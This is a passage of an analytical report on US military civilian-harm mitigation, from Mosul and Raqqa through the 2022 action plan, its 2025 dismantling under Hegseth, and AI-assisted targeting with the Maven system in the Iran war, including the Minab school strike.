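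Most strikes were "dynamic", meaning staff had not planned them in advance. Syrian fighters pinned down by snipers called for help, often leaving the Americans only minutes to assess the target and look for civilians. The militia was losing men and often preferred bringing down a whole building to searching it for one sniper. Airwars calculated that in August 2017 a bomb, missile or shell hit Raqqa every eight minutes on average. At that rate, staff had little chance to wait and watch each target, as ISAF had tried to teach its officers to do.

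By the end of the battle for Raqqa, 60 to 80 percent of the city was uninhabitable and its people resented their liberators, according to Al-Monitor's *US could have done more to limit civilian toll in Raqqa* (2022). McChrystal had warned his troops in Afghanistan about tactical victories that cause such damage and resentment.

### The commanders' defence

Townsend blamed ISIS for the deaths. He told TIME that it had taken tens of thousands of hostages in Mosul and welded doors shut on them, and he wrote in his 2017 response that it shot civilians who tried to flee. He thought the al-Jadida house was bait, which goes somewhat further than Isler's summary. Isler found that ISIS had stored the explosives there and knew about the civilians, but that the families had gone in voluntarily at their neighbour's invitation.

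He also argued that a moving front saves lives, because soldiers and civilians both die if two sides sit "flinging high-explosive ordnance at each other across a street" for three days. He refused calls for a pause at Raqqa because ISIS would use it to dig in. Holding back would also have hurt the Coalition's partners, whose losses were already heavy. U.S. Central Command reported that Iraqi forces had 1,200 to 1,500 killed and about 8,000 wounded in Mosul, and that some 1,100 Syrian fighters had died in their campaign by then.

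The AP's weekly figures do not clearly support him. Deaths from Coalition and Iraqi fire rose from 20 in the first week of the Mosul operation to 303 in a week at the end of June, as the attackers increased their pace. But by June they had reached the most crowded part of the city, where ISIS had trapped thousands of people. A slower advance might have killed as many people over a longer time, and nobody has worked out whether it would have. ISIS was responsible for about a third of the deaths in the AP's tally, and a longer siege would have given it more time to kill people.

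ISIS and time pressure can explain much of the toll, but not why nobody asked the morgue for its list or why files from finished investigations stayed on separate computers.

### What kept the lessons from carrying over

The best-supported explanation for why the lessons were lost is that the Defense Department had no permanent office for reducing civilian harm. Lewis described this gap before the Mosul and Raqqa campaigns began, and McNerney found that it remained afterward. McNerney said the department had "exactly zero permanent staff" whose sole priority was preparing the military to reduce civilian harm. The Afghan tracking cell belonged to a headquarters that closed when its mission ended, and there was no permanent office to take over its methods.

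Staff turnover made this worse, because untrained newcomers ran the casualty cells and learned on the job. But turnover can't be the whole explanation, because many senior officers had served in Afghanistan. Townsend, for example, had commanded the force in the east of the country, yet the officers' experience evidently did not turn into rules for the new war.

One reason may be that the wars had different aims. In Afghanistan, commanders spared civilians partly to win their support, whereas in Mosul and Raqqa the aim was to destroy a force holding a city. Lewis had insisted that his lessons were not only for counterinsurgency. He was right about counting casualties and comparing investigations, which would have put no Iraqi soldier in danger, but it is less clear that the limits on strikes suited the new war. Requiring officers to know a building was empty would have stopped most strikes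 in a city full of hidden families, and Iraqi or Syrian infantry would have had to clear those buildings themselves.

Pressure to finish quickly also worked against restraint. Townsend said in early 2017 that he wanted both battles over within six months, and Iraqi and American leaders feared a humanitarian disaster in western Mosul and a split among the forces fighting ISIS. President Donald Trump said in April that he had given the military "total authorization". Townsend told TIME that this let his forces fight "in a more aggressive manner", but he did not say it changed their methods much. He had issued his own directive almost four weeks before Trump took office, so the loosening had already begun.

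Faith in precision weapons was probably the main reason commanders didn't see a problem. Townsend challenged anyone to find "a more precise air campaign in the history of warfare", and Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018) describes American and British officials answering reports of civilian deaths by stressing how accurate their weapons were. The bomb at al-Jadida went through the right roof and exploded where the staff had intended, above more than a hundred people whom nobody had seen. An officer who treats accuracy as proof of care will tend to doubt a villager's list of the dead, and so see no reason to change the rule that allowed the strike.

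## What did the 2022 US plan set up, and whose experience shaped it?

Lewis had complained in 2013 that nobody was responsible for reducing civilian harm across all American operations. On 27 January 2022 the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered his department to draw up a plan to fill this gap, and he released it on 25 August. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) contains 11 objectives and 133 actions, spread over fiscal years 2022 to 2025. The total somewhat overstates the work, because nine of the actions are the same step, presenting a new policy to the secretary for approval.

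Much of the plan was about staff. It initially called for 166 posts, including 30 in a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which would analyse harm, train people and preserve lessons. Many of the others would be in the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or function. Central Command was to get 16 posts, eight for officers who would coordinate the work at headquarters, among its subordinate forces and with allies, and eight for three specialist teams.

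The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the plan's first year in *Civilian Harm* (2024). GAO reported that the department received $41.75 million for the plan in fiscal year 2023. By August 2023, the Center had hired seven people, and the Army, which ran it, hoped to have 70 by 2025.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose Central Command's staff believe an armed group is building rockets in a workshop in a small town, and they plan to bomb the workshop.

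A civilian environment team first describes the town. At full strength it has an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. They find out who lives near the workshop, when people come and go, and what the neighbouring buildings are for. If a transformer behind the workshop powers the town's water pump, the engineer should notice. A collateral damage estimate covers a defined radius around the target, so it could leave out a family two miles away who would lose their clean water.

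A red team then challenges the identification. Its members work independently of the staff who proposed the target and look for other explanations, for example that the lorries outside are delivering scrap metal rather than rocket parts. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits what one already believes. The plan also told each command to set out how certain its staff must be about a target's location and function.

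The commander then decides, and if he considers the strike lawful and worthwhile, he can order it whatever the red team thinks. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), which Austin approved that December as Instruction 3000.17, suggests steps beyond what the law requires. The commander can look for an alternative to a lawful attack, require surer identification than the law does, or pick a weapon that the crew can call off after launch. He "should" take such steps, but only as he thinks appropriate.

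A week after the bombing, a woman reports through the command's website that her two brothers died in the workshop. The command must promptly start an assessment. Its civilian harm assessment cell looks for an American operation that matches the place and date, and if it finds none, it can recommend closing the case. The outcome of her report therefore depends on complete strike records, as it did for reports to the Coalition in Mosul and Raqqa. If the cell finds the strike, people who were not directly involved in it assess all reasonably available information, including accounts from witnesses, aid groups and social media.

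Staff ask whether the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. The military nominally used that test in Raqqa, but the Instruction explains how to apply it. Staff do not need images, only reason to believe that civilians were hurt and no greater reason to believe the opposite. Read literally, this means they should find civilian harm even when the evidence is evenly balanced. Had the test been applied this way, officials could not easily have dismissed the deaths at the school near Raqqa. The Instruction also tells commands to avoid calling reports "credible" or "non-credible", the labels the Coalition had used.

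Once the commander has approved the result, he decides how to respond. He may acknowledge the deaths, offer condolences or medical care, or make a payment. Congress had authorised $3 million a year for such payments, according to CIVIC's *Reference Guide* to the defense laws. The woman cannot demand any of this, because the Instruction gives nobody an enforceable right.

The cell also records what went wrong in a common database and sends the lessons to the Center, whose analysts can compare the case with strikes elsewhere. The command publishes the results of its assessments every three months, with exceptions for secrecy, ongoing investigations and suspected disinformation.

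### What the law required

In section 936 of the August 2018 annual defense law, Congress had already required the department to put a senior civilian official in charge of a policy on civilian casualties. Officials paused their draft of that policy in 2022 so that it would match the plan, and Austin approved it as Instruction 3000.17 on 21 December 2023, more than five years after the law. Garlasco (2023), in *Pentagon Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Reduction*, called it the first official policy in the military's history to standardise how the department limits civilian harm and responds to it.

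The Instruction binds the whole department, but a later secretary can rewrite it. The Center has firmer protection because a December 2022 law, now in the U.S. Code, requires that the secretary "shall operate" it and publish a yearly report on its work. The law also requires the Center to keep a store of casualty information, recommend training and record lessons from investigations. However, it sets no minimum staff or budget and does not mention red teams, civilian environment teams or assessment cells, an omission that mattered when the department began cutting the programme in 2025.

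Both the plan and the Instruction say that the law of war does not require any of their extra steps. States can create customary international law by consistently following a practice because they believe the law requires it. By stating that it has no such obligation, the United States remains free to stop taking these steps.

### Whose experience?

Officials told GAO that nine studies were fundamental to the plan.

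| Date | Who produced it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis | Lessons on civilian casualties, largely from Afghanistan |
| April 2018 | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Review of civilian casualties |
| April 2019 | Defense Department inspector general | Targeting and casualty reports in the war against ISIS |
| May 2021 | Defense Department inspector general | Targeting and casualty reports in Central Command's region |
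| October 2021 | Air Force inspector general | The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 |
| November 2021 | Defense Department inspector general | Two commands' compliance with law-of-war policies |
| January 2022 | RAND | Policies and procedures on civilian casualties |
| February 2022 | U.S. Army Forces Command | A strike at Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019 |
| March 2022 | RAND | The battle of Raqqa |

The plan drew on the lessons of ISAF's commanders mainly through Lewis's 2013 study. The later studies mostly dealt with failures that came after those lessons. The department or researchers it paid produced all nine studies, but the department didn't always initiate them. Congress, for example, used the defense law for 2020 to order RAND's review of casualty policy.

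GAO found that the plan reflected 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations, a generous count because it included any recommendation that appeared even in part. The plan omitted the other seven, including a proposal from both RAND and the 2018 review to estimate deaths as a range. A Joint Staff official objected that an unconfirmed range was less accurate than a single figure confirmed from military information. The Instruction nevertheless allows a range when staff can't settle on a single number.

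#### The Kabul strike and the press

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his extended family. The Americans had mistaken Ahmadi for a terrorist. Seven of the dead were children, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

The strike probably explains the plan's timing better than its contents. Lewis had already identified mistakes of this kind as the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and GAO cites his 2013 study as an example of a source for the plan's objective on misidentification. By the time of the strike, the department had had his findings for eight years but had not set up red teams in its commands.

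In December 2021 the New York Times published Azmat Khan's study of the military's own casualty files. Austin issued his order less than six weeks later, the same day RAND's review came out. The order already called for the Center, common reporting and data systems, a review of how the department responded to victims, and guidance for every kind of war. In May 2022 the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, congratulated the newspaper on winning a Pulitzer Prize. He said the department had known it made mistakes, but that the reporting had reinforced its concerns and in some cases identified new ones.

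#### Advocacy groups and Congress

Advocacy groups had been working on the details for years. InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes workshops that its working group of aid organisations held throughout 2019. CIVIC and 12 other organisations wrote a model policy for the department, *Civil Society Guidance for a Model DoD Policy on Civilian Harm*. The team that drafted the 2022 plan consulted Airwars, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*, an ICRC lawyer later described the plan and the Instruction as "pushed strongly by civil society".

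Some members of Congress were impatient. Representative Ro Khanna pointed out in a *Floor Speech* that Congress had required a policy nearly four years earlier, and proposed $5 million a year to carry it out. The House bill he was speaking on included a commission on civilian harm and the Center, which Austin had ordered that January.

#### What the commands thought

Commanders also had a part in this. Austin was a retired general who had headed Central Command, and the department told GAO that the plan drew on leaders with extensive operational experience. In *DOD Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation, Response Instruction*, a story from the department's own news service, Garamone connects the policy with McChrystal's 2009 conclusion that protecting Afghans was paramount.

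But many of the officials who had to carry out the plan saw little need for it. Staff at Special Operations Command told GAO that there was no deficiency to correct. An official at Indo-Pacific Command recalled some initial resistance there, because people there thought the military already did everything it could to prevent civilian harm. A Navy official said junior staff were asking what the department was trying to fix. The department objected that these people did not speak for their commands, but GAO replied that the department had identified them as its experts on the subject.

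The plan grew only partly out of commanders' experience. Much of its content came from analysts who had studied what went wrong in the field, and the defense secretary decided to act while under pressure from the press, Congress and advocacy groups. Michael McNerney, who had led RAND's review, became the Center's director in April 2023.

### What came from Afghanistan, and what did not

The assessment cells closely resemble ISAF's tracking cell and mitigation team. The plan's standard terms for levels of certainty also have a precedent in the training that followed the Uruzgan attack in Afghanistan.

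Permanence was the most important change. ISAF's cell had closed with its mission, whereas the 2022 plan put trained people in headquarters before the next war began. Several other parts went beyond what ISAF had done:

- The civilian environment teams looked at water, power and other services as well as at who might be standing near the target.
- Future weapons reviews would consider features such as a way to abort after launch, which the Royal Air Force's Harrier pilot had to improvise.
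- The department would assess how partner forces treated civilians and could attach conditions to its help.

The plan contains no rules like those commanders had issued in Afghanistan, such as Petraeus's requirement to establish that no civilians were present, Allen's presumption that they were, or the 2012 limit on bombing homes. Those rules suited a particular war, and a single rule for every American operation might have been unworkable. The plan gave commanders better information about when they might need to order restraint and left them to write the rules.

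### Blame, measurement and large wars

Critics doubted from the start that the department would hold individuals responsible. On the day of Austin's order, Hina Shamsi of the ACLU called for a "truly systemic overhaul" and said existing policies had led to likely violations of international law. CIVIC (2022) welcomed the order but said the department had to fix structural flaws that civil society groups had long pointed out. One of the 133 actions in the plan that followed dealt with accountability, and it only required commands to issue guidance on measures they could take "where appropriate".

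The department modelled the assessments partly on its accident investigations, because people are more likely to admit mistakes if the purpose is to learn from them. The Instruction therefore directs commands to leave out findings about personal accountability when they share lessons from investigations. Assessors who find credible signs of a crime must still report them. In Afghanistan, some officers refused support to troops under fire because they feared for their careers, so more punishment would not necessarily have produced better decisions.

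That defence is fair for honest mistakes, but it doesn't answer the whole criticism. None of the files Khan obtained recorded any disciplinary action, and nothing in the new system would clearly have changed that. People directly involved in a strike cannot assess it, but the commander responsible for the operation can still approve the assessment.

GAO's main complaint was that the department tracked when each action started but had no goals for what the actions should achieve. The department rejected GAO's recommendation to set some, arguing that progress through the plan was a suitable measure and that civilian harm in recent operations had been too low to be a useful one. GAO answered that it was not asking for a target based on casualties, and suggested goals such as the share of unit commanders trained by a certain date. That share would be easy to count, but it would measure effort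 rather than whether fewer civilians died.

The most practical doubt was whether the plan could work in a large war. Officials at Africa Command told GAO that the command had carried out just over 225 strikes in Somalia between 2017 and April 2023, or about three a month. The 1991 war against Iraq began with about 5,000 strikes in 12 days, more than 400 a day. An official at Indo-Pacific Command, which was preparing for a possible war with China, wondered how anyone could guard against mistaken identity in each of hundreds or thousands of strikes.

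The department replied that the plan was scalable. The Instruction lets a command assess a series of operations together when it cannot examine each strike. This could produce a rough count of the dead but would lose much of the detail about causes that had made ISAF's records useful. Red teams would face the same difficulty, since the plan projected only four people per command in the long run. They could test the standards for identifying a class of targets, but they could not check 400 targets a day.

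Other parts of the plan should work better in a large war. Staff can map a city's hospitals, power lines and water pumps in peacetime, then use the same map however many strikes follow. RAND had found that commands planning for war against a major power were unprepared to deal with civilian harm, which is a reason to start early. By October 2023 Indo-Pacific Command was adding the subject to its exercises. The department also commissioned the research organisation CNA to study the problem, and Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) published the study as *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*.

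## Can commanders keep civilian protection in place when political leaders oppose it?

Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in January 2025, when the 2022 plan had less than a year left. He had served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army National Guard officer, and he thought American troops fought under too many rules. Within weeks his department was preparing to close the offices set up under the plan, but his senior commanders asked him to keep them.

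### How far the plan had got

A 13 May report by the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the plan's 11 objectives (the main text and the appendix differ) and partly completed the rest. The evaluators were generous because they gave credit to offices that were behind schedule but still expected to finish on time.

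Most combatant commands had assessment cells, though only a few had practised using them. The Joint Staff had revised eight doctrine manuals, including the one on targeting, and the Army had reopened a school for red teams. A shared database of civilian harm was due to start on 1 October 2025, although users who tested it had found it unusable.

The plan already had problems before Hegseth arrived. At least 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. Some actions depended on others that were late. For example, officials finished the framework for judging how allied forces treat civilians only in October 2024, which left the commands too little time to assess all their allies. The plan's steering committee did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out. The Joint Staff disputed much of this criticism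 and said it had checked the commands' progress itself, but the Inspector General replied that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence.

These delays probably would have made the plan late under any secretary, though not by much. In February 2025 the evaluators thought only 10 of the 133 actions were at risk of missing the final deadline. By July they considered all 11 objectives at risk, and the department had fully met none of them when the deadline passed that September.

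### What the commanders told Hegseth

ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) revealed that Hegseth polled the heads of the 11 combatant commands early in 2025. He gave them three options: cut 65 percent of the civilian-protection staff but keep the programme working, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. According to current and former officials, he expected the commanders to share his view that the work was "woke".

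None of the eleven commanders chose abolition. Nine chose the first option, which would cut nearly two thirds of the staff but was the most protective of the three Hegseth offered. The other two, who oversaw nuclear weapons and cyber operations, rejected all three and asked to keep the full programme. ProPublica says every commander rebuffed the idea of cuts. That is a little too strong, because nine accepted them, although Hegseth had not offered to leave the programme alone.

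Central Command, which ran operations in the Middle East under General Erik Kurilla, pressed to keep all 16 of its civilian protection staff. It argued in a memo that cuts would make "lethal operations" less efficient, because its forces would misidentify more targets and know less about the battlefield. Lewis had found the same problem in Afghanistan, and the command put it in terms that Hegseth might accept. It told Hegseth's staff that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". The passages that ProPublica quotes include no figures to support the claim about accuracy.

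The Army's civilian leadership disagreed. Its acting secretary wrote in February 2025 that the programme was redundant and that Congress should repeal the law behind it. The claim of redundancy is hard to reconcile with McNerney's complaint three years earlier that the department had no permanent staff for the work. The Army ran the Center and paid for the database, so it stood to save money and posts. The Joint Staff sided with the commanders and, in a formal request to reconsider, warned of wasted munitions, damaged alliances and failed strikes.

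### Cuts without an announced decision

The Army and the acting undersecretary for policy each sent Hegseth a proposal in February 2025 to abolish the Center or shrink it sharply. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and Instruction 3000.17. In March, staff learned that the Center and the office that handled civilian harm policy would close, Ismay and Khan reported in the New York Times. On 29 May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center.

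Yet by April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on either proposal. Even without one, the Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, and by March 2025 one command had given up most of its staff and duties under the programme. An official at another command told the Inspector General that the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. The steering committee had not met since December 2024.

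The losses were heavy, according to ProPublica and The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

| Staff | Early 2025 | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |

Admiral Brad Cooper, who succeeded Kurilla, said Central Command's original team had 10 people. The command had told Hegseth that it needed at least nine people to function. Before the cuts, the whole programme cost around $80 million a year, including $7 million for the Center.

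The Center survived because the law still required the department to have one. The Inspector General recommended that the department draw up a plan to comply with this law and with the one requiring a policy on civilian casualties. Elbridge Colby, by then the undersecretary for policy, answered in December 2025 that no plan was needed. He said the department had named a senior official for the subject, as Congress required, and the Center still had full-time staff. He added that the Center and the policy should reflect "the current leadership's priorities and direction".

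The Inspector General rejected this, because the laws also give the official and the Center specific duties. The abandoned database, for instance, was meant to serve three of the Center's nine legal purposes. But Congress had set no minimum staff, so Colby could claim that a staff of nine complied with the law. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's harm assessments until the department pushed him out, told The Intercept that his former superiors had kept "a thread of the program" mostly so they could say they were following the law.

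Colby expected a review of the Center to finish by the end of January 2026. In a July letter published by Rep. Crow's office (2026), Democratic lawmakers complained that the review was still overdue. They also asked what had happened to $11.6 million that Congress had intended for work on civilian harm that year.

### Hegseth's case

Hegseth argues that overbearing rules cost American lives and lose wars, and that the law of war provides enough restraint. "No more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement," he told hundreds of generals and admirals. But in May 2026 he testified to Congress that no country "takes more measures" than the United States to minimise civilian deaths, according to Airwars.

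Hegseth's view has some support in the Afghan record, including Captain Swenson's complaints after Ganjgal and the extra limits that Petraeus had to forbid. Lewis found no sign that restraint led to more soldiers' deaths, but he could have missed a small increase. Hegseth and the generals who defended the programme had served in the same wars but drew different lessons from them.

However, the argument doesn't fit the programme he cut very well. The 2022 plan set no rules of engagement and left commanders free to order any lawful strike. Cutting the staff therefore removed very few restrictions on troops, though it saved their commanders some time and paperwork.

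Whether the law is enough depends on what one wants it to achieve. Investigators found the Granai and al-Jadida strikes lawful, although more than 120 civilians died in the two strikes by the American military's count. Someone who shares Hegseth's view can accept such deaths for the sake of winning. The officers who disagreed with him mostly argued that such deaths made winning harder.

### The officers' reply

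A retired general told ProPublica that harm reduction and operational effectiveness were "two sides of the same coin". Others had said similar things in public. Cooper told senators in June 2025 that civilian harm "puts troops at risk", and Admiral Frank Bradley, the nominee to head Special Operations Command, called protecting civilians "critical to our success". The lawmakers' letter also quotes Matthew Isler, who investigated the al-Jadida strike and has since retired from the Air Force, saying that civilian protection "preserves combat power". In Central Florida Public Media's *Pentagon closing offices focused on reducing civilian casualties* (2025), Joseph Votel, another retired general, took a different view of the jobs than Hegseth did.

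Some of these statements deserve less weight because Cooper and Bradley were asking senators to confirm them, and the lawmakers picked quotations that suited their case. But the commanders expressed the same view in private to a secretary who did not want to hear it.

The officers defended civilian protection as a way to be more lethal, which was the argument most likely to persuade Hegseth. This also let him judge civilian protection by whether it made the military more lethal, and he did not believe them. Their argument holds when civilians are mistaken for the enemy, but it is weaker when a strike would hit a real enemy and also kill the family next door.

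### The dead in Yemen

The first major operation under Hegseth was a 52-day air and naval campaign against Yemen's Houthi movement in the spring of 2025. The department later acknowledged that three strikes that April had killed 153 civilians and wounded 243. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the department had acknowledged only two civilian deaths from all its operations in 2024.

Two strikes caused almost all of the deaths. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), a strike on the Ras Isa fuel port on 17 April killed 80 people, and one on a migrant detention centre in Saada on 28 April killed 68. The organization wants both investigated as possible war crimes. That leaves five deaths for the third strike, which the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from Sen. Reed's office, places in Sanaa.

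Outside counts are higher. Airwars recorded reports of at least 224 civilians killed in the campaign. The Costs of War Project at Brown University counted 208 killed by American air strikes in Yemen after Trump returned to office, and five from late 2023 until then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The gap is much smaller than it was in Raqqa, and it may narrow because Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen in February 2026. The official total for 2025 leaves out everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

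#### Did the cuts cause the deaths?

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who said the programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm. They may be right, because a civilian environment team should have been able to find out that a building held migrants, or how many people worked at a port.

The Yemen figures cannot confirm it, though. Two strikes caused 148 of the 153 deaths, so the year's total depended almost entirely on two decisions. The department was dismantling the programme during the campaign, and it is unclear how many of Central Command's 16 staff were still at work in April. The Center had not expected to reach full capability until the end of 2025, so there is no period of normal operation for comparison.

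On 30 January 2025 Trump also replaced President Biden's policy on strikes against terrorist targets with the one from his own first term, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Officials told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and widened the categories of target. Any of these changes could have raised the toll even if every post had been filled. A defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined the Center even if it had been fully staffed. Another said that the Center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the Yemen strikes.

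The effect on counting civilian casualties is easier to see. After American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command and found that the command had no way to receive it. In May, Cooper said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties in the war with Iran, in which his forces had by then used 13,629 munitions. He had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Official figures in the coming years could therefore be low because fewer civilians died or because fewer people were investigating.

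### Orders, posts and money

In April 2026, two months after an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, Colby proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. That is about 35 percent of the original number, and amounts to the option nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. Under his plan, the regional commands would get their teams back, and the Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commands endorsed the idea, and one defense official told ProPublica that without them the programme would be "dead".

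On 31 August, the Pentagon was still considering partially restoring its civilian protection program (Bowman and Fadel, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*), and no decision appears to have become public by early December. In September, allied governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States had helped found the group but sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

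The commanders' support probably kept the programme from disappearing and made a revival possible, but it could not keep the staff in their posts. McChrystal had been able to restrict air strikes largely on his own authority, and the most senior American officer already supported him. The 2022 plan depended on salaries, software and training, which the secretary, the Army and Congress controlled. Making civilian protection permanent had meant moving it from a general's orders to the department's budget, over which later commanders had less influence.

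It is also not obvious that generals should be able to win such a dispute. In the American system, elected leaders and their appointees decide how the country fights within the law. If officers could override them to spare civilians, they could also override them to bomb more freely. Congress can overrule a secretary, but nine people were enough to appear to satisfy the law it had written. Cooper could still refuse a strike on his own authority, but he had one person left to help him find out which strikes to refuse.

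## What do machines already do in choosing targets?

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Central Command had lost most of the staff who helped it avoid harming civilians, but it had software that helped officers find and rank targets in seconds. People still approved the targets, so a good deal depended on what the software showed them and how long they had to check it.

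### From sorting data to opening fire

Targeting systems differ mainly in how much they leave for a person to decide. The most limited only sort data. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used image recognition to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, and analysts interpreted what it found. Decision-support systems go further and propose or rank targets for people to approve.

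An automated targeting system selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each strike. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can do this against incoming missiles. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. A person still chooses when to launch the drone or switch on the gun, and what kind of object each may attack.

Missiles and radars are fairly easy for a sensor to recognise, but hidden soldiers are not. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting caught fewer than half of the targets because of camouflage.

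### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is a decision-support system. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program, where officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents.

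Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance while planners prepared for the war on Iran, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Officers also used Maven's AI tools to evaluate strikes afterwards. American officials said that Maven also helped choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

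O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. By 11 March, Central Command alone had hit 5,500, or about 460 a day. The 1991 air war against Iraq began at more than 400 strikes a day without software like Maven. The comparison is rough because strikes and targets are different units, but it suggests that Maven may mainly have saved staff time on each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, said that AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or days into seconds.

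Cooper also said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former defense official described the process to the Post: staff nominate a target, lawyers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Cooper's statement is probably accurate, but it covers only the last step. An officer working through a ranked list decides on the targets it contains and may have little time to ask where each one came from. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing the intelligence was "exceedingly small". Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

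Maven's current error rate is unclear. Pentagon figures published in 2024 showed that it identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Image recognition has improved since then, so the current version is probably more accurate.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while children were in class.

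The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, it was fenced off from the base and the watchtowers were removed. The school gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The changes were visible in satellite images, and the school was also in Iranian business listings.

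The American records still described a military site. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of potential targets, and each entry has an office responsible for updating it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

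An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times but never corrected its entry.

Commanders reportedly had another chance to catch the mistake. The platform staff used to develop targets displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, sources told CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The reported warnings were about the age of the information and did not identify the building as a school. Analysts can also check the intelligence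 behind a target, but this vetting was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

At al-Jadida in Mosul, the officer who approved the bomb had no report of the families downstairs. In the case of Minab, someone in the American system had noticed and recorded the error more than six years earlier.

#### The dead

Iranian state media first reported at least 175 deaths. Later reports put the state media's count at either 168 children and 14 teachers or 168 people in all. The Minab prosecutor's final count was 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a piece hostile to the administration, gives this breakdown. Of the 120 pupils killed, 73 were boys, though news reports often called the school a girls' school.

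*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian officials had little reason to lower their own figure, and the two later counts nearly agree, so about 156 is the most credible toll.

Accounts also differ on whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles. According to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents after the first strike, and a second strike then hit that room. A father told the Post that he had been called to collect his children and was already waiting outside when the first missile hit the school. He heard two more blasts five or ten seconds later. If he is right, nobody had time to reconsider. A media organisation with government ties was present when he spoke, though it is hard to see how the timing he described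 would have served the government.

#### The investigation

President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by 12 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command held on to it.

By early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. An official told CNN that the formal investigation had replaced it. Another source said that "the Pentagon was in damage control". A year earlier, such a review had undermined Trump's claims about American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had then lost his job. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews,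 though others who were still planning strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. Officials told The Intercept that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence could not investigate the strike.

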